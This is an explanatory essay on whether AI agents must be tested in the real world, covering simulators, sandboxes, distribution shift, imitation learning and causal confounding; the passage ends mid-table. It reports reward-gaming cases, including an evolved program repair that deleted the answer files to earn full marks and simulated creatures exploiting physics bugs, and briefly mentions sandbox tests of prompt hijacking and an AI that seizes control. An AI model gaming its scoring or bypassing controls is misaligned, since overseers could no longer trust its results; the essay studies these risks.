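# Must an AI system be tested in the real world before deployment? What simulation can and cannot prepare an agent for

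## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps and receives their consequences as new input. Some agents use software to write code, book travel or answer customers, while others drive cars or move robot arms. Developers usually train and test agents in artificial settings before letting them near real users, because mistakes there do little harm. Researchers disagree about how well this can prepare an agent. Some abilities may come only from acting in the real world, and some failures may appear only there. If so, passing tests in artificial settings is not enough, and somebody has to try the agent among real people, who bear the risk if something goes wrong.

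Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules, perhaps asks for a photograph, and then refunds the money, refuses, or hands the case to staff.

*AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field (Xu, 2026), describes this kind of work as a loop. At each step the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information and proposes an action. A checking component accepts or blocks the proposal. An accepted action changes the environment, and the next observation reflects that change. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a trained network, and in the refund agent's case it is a large language model. The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes, whether real or simulated. For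 the refund agent, it includes the customer, the order records and the payment system.

Some actions in the loop are harder to undo than others. Looking up an order is harmless, but Xu classes payments as high-risk, irreversible operations that call for extra checks or a human's confirmation. A shop that let an untested agent learn by making real payments would lose money each time the agent paid out by mistake.

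### Simulators and sandboxes

A simulator is a program that stands in for part of the world and computes the effects the agent's actions would have. The shop's developers might write one with invented orders, a fake payment service and a second language model that plays the customers. A sandbox is a bounded setting meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, such as a copy of the shop's software on a machine with no connection to the bank. Developers often use the two together, but a simulator can also run outside a sandbox, on a machine with open internet access. A sandbox can also contain the shop's real refund software, with nothing simulated.

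People often use "sandbox" more loosely than this. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, note that in computer security the word means a restriction on what an untrusted program may do, while AI researchers also apply it to simulators, digital twins (virtual copies that live data keeps in step with a physical object) and supervised trials. They complain that the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence. Their own definition is also broad enough to include supervised experiments in the real world. Asking whether an agent must leave the sandbox before release makes sense only under the narrower security meaning, which places a trial with real customers outside the sandbox.

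The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers can test an agent first in simulation and then in a sandbox. The simulation uses "mock worlds" of synthetic websites, company documents and emails, in which testers hide private data, passwords and text designed to hijack the agent. The sandbox isolates the agent's files, network and credentials and imitates outside services, so an attempt to delete records or transfer money is logged but has no effect outside the sandbox. The survey recommends keeping two such sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its controls.

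### Fidelity, coverage and distribution shift

An artificial environment can fall short in fidelity or in coverage. Fidelity is how closely it reproduces the situations it contains. Coverage is how many of the situations the system will meet in deployment it includes. The mock shop has poor fidelity if its simulated customers always write calm, complete sentences. It has poor coverage if no simulated customer ever returns a gift without a receipt, and making the existing customers more lifelike will not fix that.

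In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a small failure of fidelity by running matched smart-home scenarios in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera recorded what the lights did. All 240 light trials passed in simulation, but the camera caught 42 failures, each shorter than a second. In one set of five pilot trials, the agent sent a command to switch a light off and checked the result a tenth of a second later. All five passed in simulation, but the camera showed the light still on each time. Given time to settle, the light was off in every trial, so the simulator predicted the final state correctly but got the timing wrong.

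A slow lamp hurts nobody, which is why the researchers used one; the case they had in mind was a space heater on a smart plug. They call an approval that does not hold up in the world a false clearance, and define its risk as a conditional probability:

Pr(the system fails in the world | it passed in simulation)

The figure holds only for one property, one moment of checking and one installation. A refund agent has the same ambiguity, since "refund issued" appearing on the screen and money reaching the customer's account are different events, days apart. Adding a second simulator did not help Zhan and colleagues either. It agreed with the original on every case that both could run, and only physical measurement exposed the blind spots the two simulators shared.

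Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets later. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write p₀ for the distribution of situations in training and p* for the one in use. When the two differ, they want a system to perform well often on p* and to detect when it is performing badly. The second is harder to achieve. In their example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. The shop's agent might learn from ten quiet months of orders and then face the returns that follow Christmas, or a group of fraudsters who have worked out which stories it accepts. It could keep paying out as confidently as before. Good coverage at release does not give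 lasting protection, because customers change.

### Training in simulation and testing in simulation

Developers can use a simulated environment to train an agent in a skill or to test it. In training, the agent tries actions and receives a score, which the developers' algorithm uses to adjust the policy. In testing, the developers keep the policy fixed and try to predict how it will behave. A simulator may be good enough for one of these uses and not the other.

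Crude simulators can be useful for training because a modest amount of real experience may later correct any odd habits the agent picks up from simulated customers. What counts is how well the agent performs after that correction. Developers also have practical reasons to train in simulation. Xu lists slow and costly tool calls, rewards that come late or seldom, and safety limits on what an agent may try. If developers act on a test result straight away, however, there is no later stage to correct its errors. Singh and colleagues say that a low-stakes debugging claim may tolerate coarse physics, whereas a claim about deployment needs evidence for every channel on which its safety argument depends. They treat such a claim as no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. For example, very realistic simulated customers would not make up for a simulated payment service that never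 times out.

A simulation too crude for training may still be useful for testing, because developers learn more from a failure in a crude test than from a pass. If the agent pays the same refund twice in the mock shop, they have probably found a real fault, even if the simulated customer is unrealistic. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) proposed a set of toy simulated environments on this principle, as a possible forerunner of a standard safety test suite. The two learning algorithms it tested became good at earning the visible reward but failed the problems in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted.

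Using the same simulator for training and testing creates another problem. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that learning agents were already finding and exploiting bugs in their environments, such as glitches that let them win video games. An agent trained in the mock shop might learn that simulated customers give up after two refusals, and so refuse every customer twice. A test in the same mock shop would then reward the agent for this habit instead of failing it.

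### Necessary, sufficient, permissible

"Test it in the real world first" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

1. Real-world testing is necessary for safety: some failures that matter will not show up anywhere else.

2. Real-world testing is sufficient for safety: an agent that has come through it is fit for release.

3. Real-world testing is permissible, even when a failure during the test could harm outsiders.

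Real-world testing before deployment may well be necessary for some AI systems but not others. A program that sorts a shop's product photographs might not need a public trial, while an agent that handles refunds may need one because it will face fraudsters, whose inventiveness is hard to simulate.

Sufficiency is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to defend without qualification. Singh and colleagues describe stages of testing that run from a fixed benchmark through a supervised field trial to monitoring after release, and hold that none makes the others redundant. Testers cannot recover a software timing fault from a field trial if nobody logged it, and they need physical tests to establish how fast a relay responds. Processing honest customers' refunds for a month would give little evidence of how a system would handle organised fraud in the fifth month.

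Permissibility is a moral question, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) addresses for technology in general in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of its operation to assess its benefits and risks on that basis. He says simulations and laboratory work help, but large uncertainties often shrink only once the technology is in society, so introducing it amounts to a social experiment even if nobody calls it one.

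Medical experiments on people rely partly on informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that this can work for experiments with new technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect. The shop in the example can ask its customers whether they mind dealing with an agent on trial, but it can't ask the stranger whose stolen card a fraudster will use. Asking everyone would also give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. And the information a rational person would want before agreeing may not exist yet, because the experiment is meant to produce it. Other writers had suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still consent. He builds his framework on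 four broader principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy, and justice.

Needing a real-world trial does not give developers the right to run it. If only such a trial could reveal a certain failure, and that failure would do intolerable harm to people who never agreed to the risk, the developers may have to leave the question unanswered and perhaps abandon the product.

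### How a real-world test can come before deployment

A real-world trial can come before deployment, although both have real consequences. Deployment is use of the system for its intended purpose beyond a limited trial. A real-world trial is limited operation among real people or systems, with safeguards, to learn how the system behaves. An agent that pays refunds to real customers may therefore still be on trial. The shop could let it handle fifty customers a week who have agreed to take part, cap each refund at twenty pounds, have an employee approve every payment, and stop the moment something looks wrong. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. If the developer meets certain conditions, temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory does not count as putting it on the market.

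Each of these limits removes something from the test. If the shop caps payments at twenty pounds, it won't learn how the agent handles a claim for two thousand, and if an employee approves every payment, it won't see how the agent acts unsupervised. A supervised field trial can still do harm, and Singh and colleagues list direct harm and loss of privacy as its characteristic drawbacks. There is also no sharp point at which a trial becomes deployment, because developers who practise staged release widen access step by step.

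### The 2016 statement, and the positions today

Amodei and colleagues discuss the choice between simulation and reality as part of the problem of safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do. The worst outcome in a video game is a lost score, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Amodei and colleagues grant that programming in a rule against each known danger works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They doubt that this will work for an agent that runs a power grid.

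Simulated exploration is one of several remedies the paper considers. The more an agent explores in simulation, the less opportunity there is for catastrophe. But the paper says it will "probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. It suggests that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more cautiously in the world. Bounded exploration, another remedy, is an early form of the limited trial. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can experiment freely because a human or another policy has time to rescue it.

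This is a hedged judgement about how an agent learns, supported by a single reason and no experiment. Using it to show that *testing* must happen in the real world requires a further assumption, that whatever the simulator fails to capture would also hide failures from the testers. That is plausible, but the passage contains no argument for it. Even the claim about learning might be weakened by another suggestion in the same list, that expert demonstrations could perhaps remove the need for exploration altogether.

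Some people think developers should find and fix as many problems as they can in simulation before giving an agent real tools. Others would also require a real-world trial, with limited operation among real people, because they think no simulation is complete enough to justify going straight to full release. These views are compatible, and the dispute is mostly over whether the trial is optional. A third camp thinks neither simulation nor a real-world trial is adequate for testing the gravest failures, such as an AI system that takes control and that nobody can then stop. A simulation may fail to bring out the behaviour, and a real trial that did bring it out would be the disaster itself. For this reason, some have proposed raising and testing an AI wholly inside a simulated world.

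## What an agent learns by acting that it cannot learn by watching

Amodei and colleagues thought agents would probably always need some exploration in the real world. If watching were enough, the shop with the refund agent could avoid exploration altogether. It could use its years of refund records to train a network to copy its staff, and nobody would lose money while the network learned.

Copying can fail for at least three reasons. Small mistakes can take the agent into situations that the people it copies never faced. An action may appear alongside good results in the records without causing them. And an agent that only watches never tries the actions it wrongly rates as good, so nothing corrects it.

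### Small errors that compound

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each situation the expert faced. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) pointed out that the network's own actions influence what it sees next, so the situations it meets in use cannot be assumed to resemble those in training. If it steers a car too far left, for example, it next sees the road from too far left, and a careful driver's records contain few such views. Developers often make this assumption anyway when they treat imitation as an ordinary prediction problem, like labeling photographs, where a mistake on one input does not change the next.

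Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the chance that the policy errs at a step, measured on the situations the expert met. If a single step costs at most 1, Ross and Bagnell's result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost under the learned policy and J(π*) the expert's. The T² is not just caution in the proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the task's length.

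An agent performing a task of T = 100 steps, with an error chance of ε = 0.001 at each step, has about a 0.1 chance of making an error somewhere in the task. If it never recovers from an error, it loses every later step too. That is about 50 steps on average, since the error may come early or late, so the expected loss is about 5 steps, or T²ε/2. If the agent recovers in one step, the expected loss is only Tε, or 0.1 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected loss to nearly 20 steps without recovery, but only to 0.2 with it. The error chance per step is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what happens after a mistake.

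More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a good expert seldom gets into trouble and so seldom shows how to get out of it. Ross and Bagnell's earlier remedy was to hand control over gradually from the expert to the learner. The later algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each situation together with the expert's action.
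2. The developers train a policy to copy the expert on these records.
3. They let the policy perform the task, mistakes included, and record the situations it gets into.
4. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
5. The developers add the answers to all the earlier records, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

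The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the records with situations a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most about uTε. Here ε measures how well a policy can match the expert in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. For example, practice may make the refund agent less likely to send money to a fraudster, but it won't recover money already sent.

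Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer a go-kart around a track floating in space. A controller that only copied these laps kept falling off, no matter how many it was given, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copying policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert's records didn't include that position. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner's moves for that position were then added to their training data, and they learned to get free. The best of them covered about 3,000 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

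In DAgger, the learner's actions determine which situations come up, and the expert supplies the correct action for each one. Someone who had predicted that Mario would get stuck could have recorded a few examples of him getting free and skipped that part of the practice. Letting the learner act is valuable because people are bad at predicting which mistakes a network will make.

### Cause and correlation

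An agent that copied perfectly and had unlimited records could still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose the shop's staff offer some complaining customers a discount to keep them. In the records, the shop kept 86% of the customers who got a discount and 63.5% of those who did not. An agent that learned from these figures would offer everyone a discount.

The picture changes once the customers' moods are known:

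| Customers | Kept with a discount | Kept without a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% of 90 customers | 95% of 10 customers |
| Angry | 50% of 10 customers | 60% of 90 customers |
| All | 86% of 100 customers | 63.5% of 100 customers |

Calm customers and angry customers both stay more often without a discount. The discount appears to help only because staff gave it mostly to calm people, who tend to stay anyway. Mood is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the result.

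If the staff had written down each customer's mood, the agent could compare calm customers with calm ones and angry with angry, and learn the truth without offering a single discount. If they did not, more records of the same kind will only make the wrong answer more precise. Somebody has to break the link between mood and discount, for instance by tossing a coin for each customer. Half of these customers are calm and half angry, so with random discounts the shop would keep 70% of those who got one and 77.5% of those who didn't. In the notation of causal inference,

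P(stays | discount) = 0.86, but P(stays | do(discount)) = 0.70

where "do" marks an action that someone imposes regardless of the usual reasons for it.

To tell a 70% retention rate from 77.5% by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), the shop would need about 540 customers in each group. During the trial, it would lose about 40 customers it could have kept by giving no discounts. But the agent doesn't have to run the trial itself. If a manager assigned the discounts by coin toss last year and kept the results, the agent can learn from those.

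Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a related problem with sequence models, which include language models. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a record from the items before it. When developers use one as an agent, it bases its predictions partly on items it produced itself.

In their example there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert's choices, without the information behind them, learns that the opened box always holds the prize. That is true of the recordings. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only pick at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1:

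P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but its choice of an action is not evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the mistake of treating that choice as evidence.

The refund agent could make the same mistake. Suppose staff could see the courier's damage reports, which the chat transcripts leave out, and wrote "I can see the parcel was damaged" only when it was true. An agent trained on the transcripts might write that sentence because it often appears at that point in a chat, then treat it as evidence and pay the refund. The problem goes away if the agent can also see the damage reports, or can infer the same information from what else it sees. Otherwise, the developers have to train it to treat its own words differently from what it reads.

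### Correcting one's own mistakes

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent that watches can do as well as one that acts when both learn from exactly the same experience. They trained two agents of identical design on Atari video games. Each agent had a network that estimated how many points each available move would eventually bring, and it mostly chose the move with the highest estimate. The active agent played, and both networks trained on its games, using the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests and did not learn from those games. The researchers called this "tandem" learning.

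Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally did far worse than the active one across 57 Atari games and in several simpler control tasks. After 100 million steps, the two agents' top choices differed in more than three-quarters of situations on average.

The proposed explanation concerns moves that a skilled player seldom makes. The network has to estimate the value of those moves, and some of the estimates are too high. When the active agent overrates a move, it tries the move, does badly and lowers its estimate. The moves that the passive agent overrates are often ones the active agent has no reason to play, so their bad results don't appear in the data the passive agent learns from. The error lasts until the test, when the passive agent acts on it.

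In another version, the researchers trained one agent to play and then split it into two identical copies. They froze one copy and trained the other on the games the frozen copy went on to play. The second copy started with all the skill of the first, but watching was not enough to maintain it, and its play collapsed in all but the easiest games. When 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the performance gap shrank substantially, and with half, it closed.

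Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that generating at least some of one's own experience is "for the most part *necessary*" for learning to act. Their evidence covers only networks that learn from points in games and fairly simple control tasks, and part of the passive agent's difficulty came from narrow data. The gap between the active and passive agents shrank when the active agent made more random moves, which added more bad moves to the data. Other researchers had obtained good results from passive learning with a store of 200 million steps. The standard tandem set-up kept only the latest million, which Ostrovski and colleagues suspect is why its results were worse. Broader records might therefore partly substitute for acting.

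The tandem design copies a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and the mechanism carried the other along, so that both saw much the same moving scene. The researchers then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", an apparatus with a shallow side and an apparent drop. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, while the passengers showed no sign of doing so. In 1970 Hein and colleagues had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten then passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

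The kitten experiment proved hard to replicate. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention learned to judge depth without walking, and the researchers concluded that passengers in the original carousel had probably just paid less attention. The go-cart kittens weren't purely watching, but the original result is still less certain than its fame suggests. The tandem experiments are better evidence for artificial agents because both networks process every batch of data, so differences in attention cannot explain the gap between them.

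### How much can an agent learn by watching?

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment by observing another's experiments. They built simple simulated environments with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed. It then received a goal, such as raising E as far as possible, and used its findings to choose the best action. The learning agent trained only by imitating recordings of the expert.

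D had no influence on E in any of those recordings. The agent then acted in worlds where changing D was the best way to change E, or where the best action worked through D. It experimented, found the link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered in any one episode, it also experimented on the right five even when that set was new to it.

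So an agent can learn from passive data how to find causes. It could do this because the recordings included an expert's experiments and their results, and because it was free to act during the test. Observing alone at that stage was not enough. In the shop, an agent that had read about randomised trials might well suggest tossing a coin to decide who gets a discount, but it wouldn't know the answer until somebody ran the trial.

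Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word in text. In their puzzle, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the model had to find which feature mattered. It could change an object's feature to test a guess. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the features ever mattered. The model then solved puzzles where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

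They argue that an agent can learn much more from text than from records like the shop's. A scientific article describes what somebody did, what happened and why, as does an account of fixing a bug in a program. The article's data are still experimental even if the reader did not run the experiment. Such accounts probably help with compounding errors too, since they are full of mistakes and recoveries, which the expert's laps in the kart game lacked.

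This helps explain why language models can adapt to examples in a prompt or use software tools, skills that seem to require practice. It is unclear how much of this ability comes from text, because developers also fine-tune many of these models with feedback on their own answers. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies, and they point out that the worlds they tested were tiny and contained no causal loops. Still, their results are evidence against the claim that a system trained on passive data can only repeat what it has read about causes.

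### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a much more ambitious case for learning by acting. They accept that training on human text gave models a wide range of abilities, but argue that copying people is unlikely on its own to take a system beyond people in many important fields. They predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability "by learning predominantly from experience". These agents would learn over long streams of interaction instead of short conversations, and their rewards would come from the effects of their actions instead of a person's judgement of those actions beforehand.

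Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, describes how Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience. Their first example from the era of experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove mathematical statements by interacting with a program that checks formal proofs. AlphaProof is a good example of learning by doing, but it learned under about the easiest conditions an agent could have, because the program can check any number of proofs reliably and a failed proof harms nobody.

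In most work, an agent gets no such verdict. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) supports part of Silver and Sutton's case, reporting that most language agents still learn from expert examples, which are hard to collect in large numbers and lead to poor generalisation. But it also finds that learning from rewards remains difficult in many settings, because websites often give no checkable sign of success and tasks with many tool calls take a long time to run. It proposes a middle way, in which the agent tries its own actions and trains on what happens next, without any score. The refund agent, for example, might submit a form without an order number and learn that an error message follows. Where a score does exist, an agent trained this way is a better starting point for later training on rewards.

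*Echo* (2026) finds the same obstacle with agents already at work. They gather vast amounts of experience, but nothing automatically tells them whether an action achieved what the user wanted. The refund agent gets the same "refund issued" message whether the refund was deserved or fraudulent. *Echo* tries to get that judgement from users' refinements of the agent's work. Part of what the agent learns therefore still comes from people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes experience will replace human data.

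There is also evidence that an agent can learn a lot from a little experience. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a method called Experience Distillation. A language model first gathers experience by acting. It then revisits points in the record with that experience in its prompt, which improves its decisions, and the developers train it to make the same decisions without that experience in the prompt. This second stage needs no further interaction. Other methods reduce the need for interaction by reusing old data or by training on experience generated by a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action.

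On this evidence, Silver and Sutton are right that an agent's own experience can teach it things that expert examples do not. Their stronger prediction, that experience will become the *main* source of ability, is best supported for tasks where a program can check the result. The newer methods for language agents use experience to improve a model that has already learned from a great deal of human text.

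### Interaction with what?

Nearly all of these agents acted in software. Ross and colleagues used two video games, Ostrovski and colleagues used Atari games and other simulated tasks, and Lampinen and colleagues wrote their own small simulated environments. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker. Even Held and Hein's kittens learned in a laboratory carousel and then used the skill on a different apparatus.

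Anyone who wants to conclude from this work that an agent must practise in the real world therefore needs another premise:

1. The agent cannot acquire some ability without acting and receiving the consequences.
2. No available simulator returns the consequences that matter for that ability.
3. So the agent has to act in the real world to acquire it.

The experiments support the first premise for certain abilities and learning methods. They do not settle the second premise, whose plausibility depends on what the agent needs to learn.

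To correct compounding errors, a simulator has to contain the situations that the agent's mistakes lead to, and respond correctly when the agent tries to recover. The mock shop can easily do this for a mistyped order number, but it will have more trouble with a customer whom the agent has insulted. To correct an agent that overrates bad actions, the simulator has to return a bad result whenever the agent tries one. A mock shop whose customers give up after two refusals does not do this.

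Hidden causes are harder still to simulate, because the simulator must already contain their correct effects. Suppose the developers build simulated customers from the shop's records, which do not mention mood. Simulated customers who get a discount will then stay 86% of the time, and even a randomised trial on a million of them will reproduce the mistake. Developers who knew how mood and discounts really worked could correct the simulation, but they would have little need for the trial. That knowledge has to come from real customers, though someone other than the agent could gather it, and may have done so years ago.

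## What a test environment leaves out

Whether an agent has to practise in the real world depends on whether a simulator can reproduce the consequences that matter. One argument against simulators is that any development environment is a strict subset of reality. The world contains everything in the mock shop and a great deal more, so an agent prepared in the shop is unprepared for the rest. If this argument were sound, every test environment would fail for the same reason, and nobody would need to examine simulated customers one by one.

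"Subset of reality" could mean that the sandbox is physically part of the world, or that the simulator represents only part of the world. The first claim is true but proves little about testing. People usually mean something closer to the second, which is not quite accurate.

### Two meanings of "subset"

The mock shop runs on a physical computer, and a program under test can act on that computer as well as on the shop. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 stories from more than fifty researchers who had used simulated evolution, a method that scores many candidate designs and breeds new ones from the best. In one story, researchers used the method to repair a faulty program. They scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores, though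 their code was plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, which caused the scoring program to give every candidate full marks.

*Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) points out that an agent inside its environment cannot model that environment in every detail, because the model would have to include the whole agent. A simulator has the same limit, since it is also part of the world it simulates. A test can still be useful without a complete copy of the world. People learn to swim in pools, for example, though they don't learn to handle currents there.

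Simulators leave out parts of reality, but they also contain things that reality lacks. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator calculated their movements with a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but built up errors when body parts moved fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, which gave them energy that had no physical source and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air.

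Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes carried the robots quickly across the floor.

A simulator can leave out parts of the real world, and it can also allow things the world doesn't, such as movements no real robot could make. A test may miss failures caused by what the simulator leaves out. An agent may also learn a habit that works only in the simulator, such as refusing every customer twice.

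Developers can often fix a simulator's errors once they see them. After Sims patched his simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. One correction was not enough for another group, which was searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Physicists had carefully checked the group's model of the forces between atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

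People remember and retell stories like these because they are surprising, so the collection can't show how often such exploits happen. It does show that a search can find errors the simulator's builders didn't know about. Simulators that are learned models may be harder to correct. Singh and colleagues discuss Cosmos, a model that generates realistic scenes for training robots. The scenes can look right even when objects touch and push each other in physically impossible ways. An engineer can compare a parameter in an ordinary physics simulator with measurements, but a learned simulator needs separate tests of whether its physics is accurate.

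### Kinds of omission

Some test environments lack situations that matter. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving test that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with brakes that respond late.

The situation a test environment leaves out can be very ordinary. In the lava world, one of the toy environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The researchers trained two learning algorithms for a million steps each, then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. With the bridge moved, the algorithms' average scores were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. They had trained on only one map. Training on many might well have prevented this, but only if someone had thought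 to vary the bridge's position.

Other test environments contain the right situation but return the wrong outcome. Singh and colleagues note that a correct command can destabilise a machine if it arrives late, and that a simulator with an idealised clock may hide this. If the simulated payment service in the mock shop always responded immediately, the agent would never learn what to do when the real service does not respond, and might send the same refund again.

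Simulated people often fail to react as real people would. A fraudster whose story fails today may try another tomorrow and tell his friends which one worked. Programmers can build some of this in. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has a room with two boxes, where a simulated foe predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the other box. One of the two algorithms tested correctly learned to choose at random. The other learned to bump into a wall until the random moves built into its training took it to a box. This worked badly once the researchers reduced those moves. Unlike real fraudsters, who can change their tactics, the foe always followed one simple rule.

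A test can also leave out the staff who work alongside an agent. Singh and colleagues observe that human operators may mask failures, cause delays or provide ways to recover that the test does not represent. If the shop's staff quietly correct odd refunds every evening, the agent will look better in the shop than it is.

Some consequences arrive after the test has ended. When Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, he measured their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Sims corrected this by letting each creature settle before he began to reward movement. The shop could make the same mistake by scoring its agent at the end of each chat, because a customer the agent wrongly refused may complain a week later, and a fraudster who succeeded may come back next month.

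### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis suggests that even a simulator without these omissions might not fully prepare an agent. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who set out the hypothesis in a 2024 paper, hold that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent cannot represent the best policy, according to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which announced an earlier talk by Javed. The agent could not store everything a perfect simulator could teach, so it would do better to keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current situation. For instance, a refund agent might adapt to Christmas returns and then forget most of what it had learned once they were over.

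Earlier researchers modelled a world too big for its agent by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the agent as a program running inside its environment. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change by a simple rule and can carry out any computation. Because the environment contains the agent, it is always larger than the agent, however large the agent grows.

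They then give the agent a goal called interactivity, which favours behaviour that becomes more complex but stays predictable from the agent's own experience. Any agent that stops learning does worse on this goal than it could. That result depends heavily on the goal, which requires continual change. An agent that handles a shop's refunds only has to get them right, and a fixed policy might do that for years.

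If the hypothesis is right, a month among real customers is also too short for an agent to learn everything. The hypothesis therefore supports letting agents go on learning after release, or at least continuing to check them, more than it supports a real-world trial beforehand. Its supporters also still see a use for simulators. Lewandowski and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on an artificial problem of their own. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) sets out to formalise two requirements for simulated environments that would reflect the complexity of continual learning while letting researchers try out algorithms on a small scale.

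### How small errors add up

A simulator may contain every relevant situation and still be slightly wrong about what happens next. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on the resulting difference between the total reward a fixed policy would earn in the simulator and in the world.

Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts for gᵗ of its value, where g is a discount slightly below 1. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − g). Let e be the error in the simulator's transitions, measured in total variation. This means that for any event that might happen next, the simulator's probability and the real one differ by at most e. If the rewards themselves are right, the lemma is

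|V(simulator) − V(world)| ≤ g·e / (1 − g)²

where V is the policy's expected total reward. What happens after any one step is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − g), so an error of e at that step can change the expected total by at most g·e/(1 − g). The same error can occur at every later step, and adding up all the steps with their discounts brings in the second factor of 1/(1 − g).

| Discount g | Highest possible total | Largest error when e = 0.001 |
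|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 |
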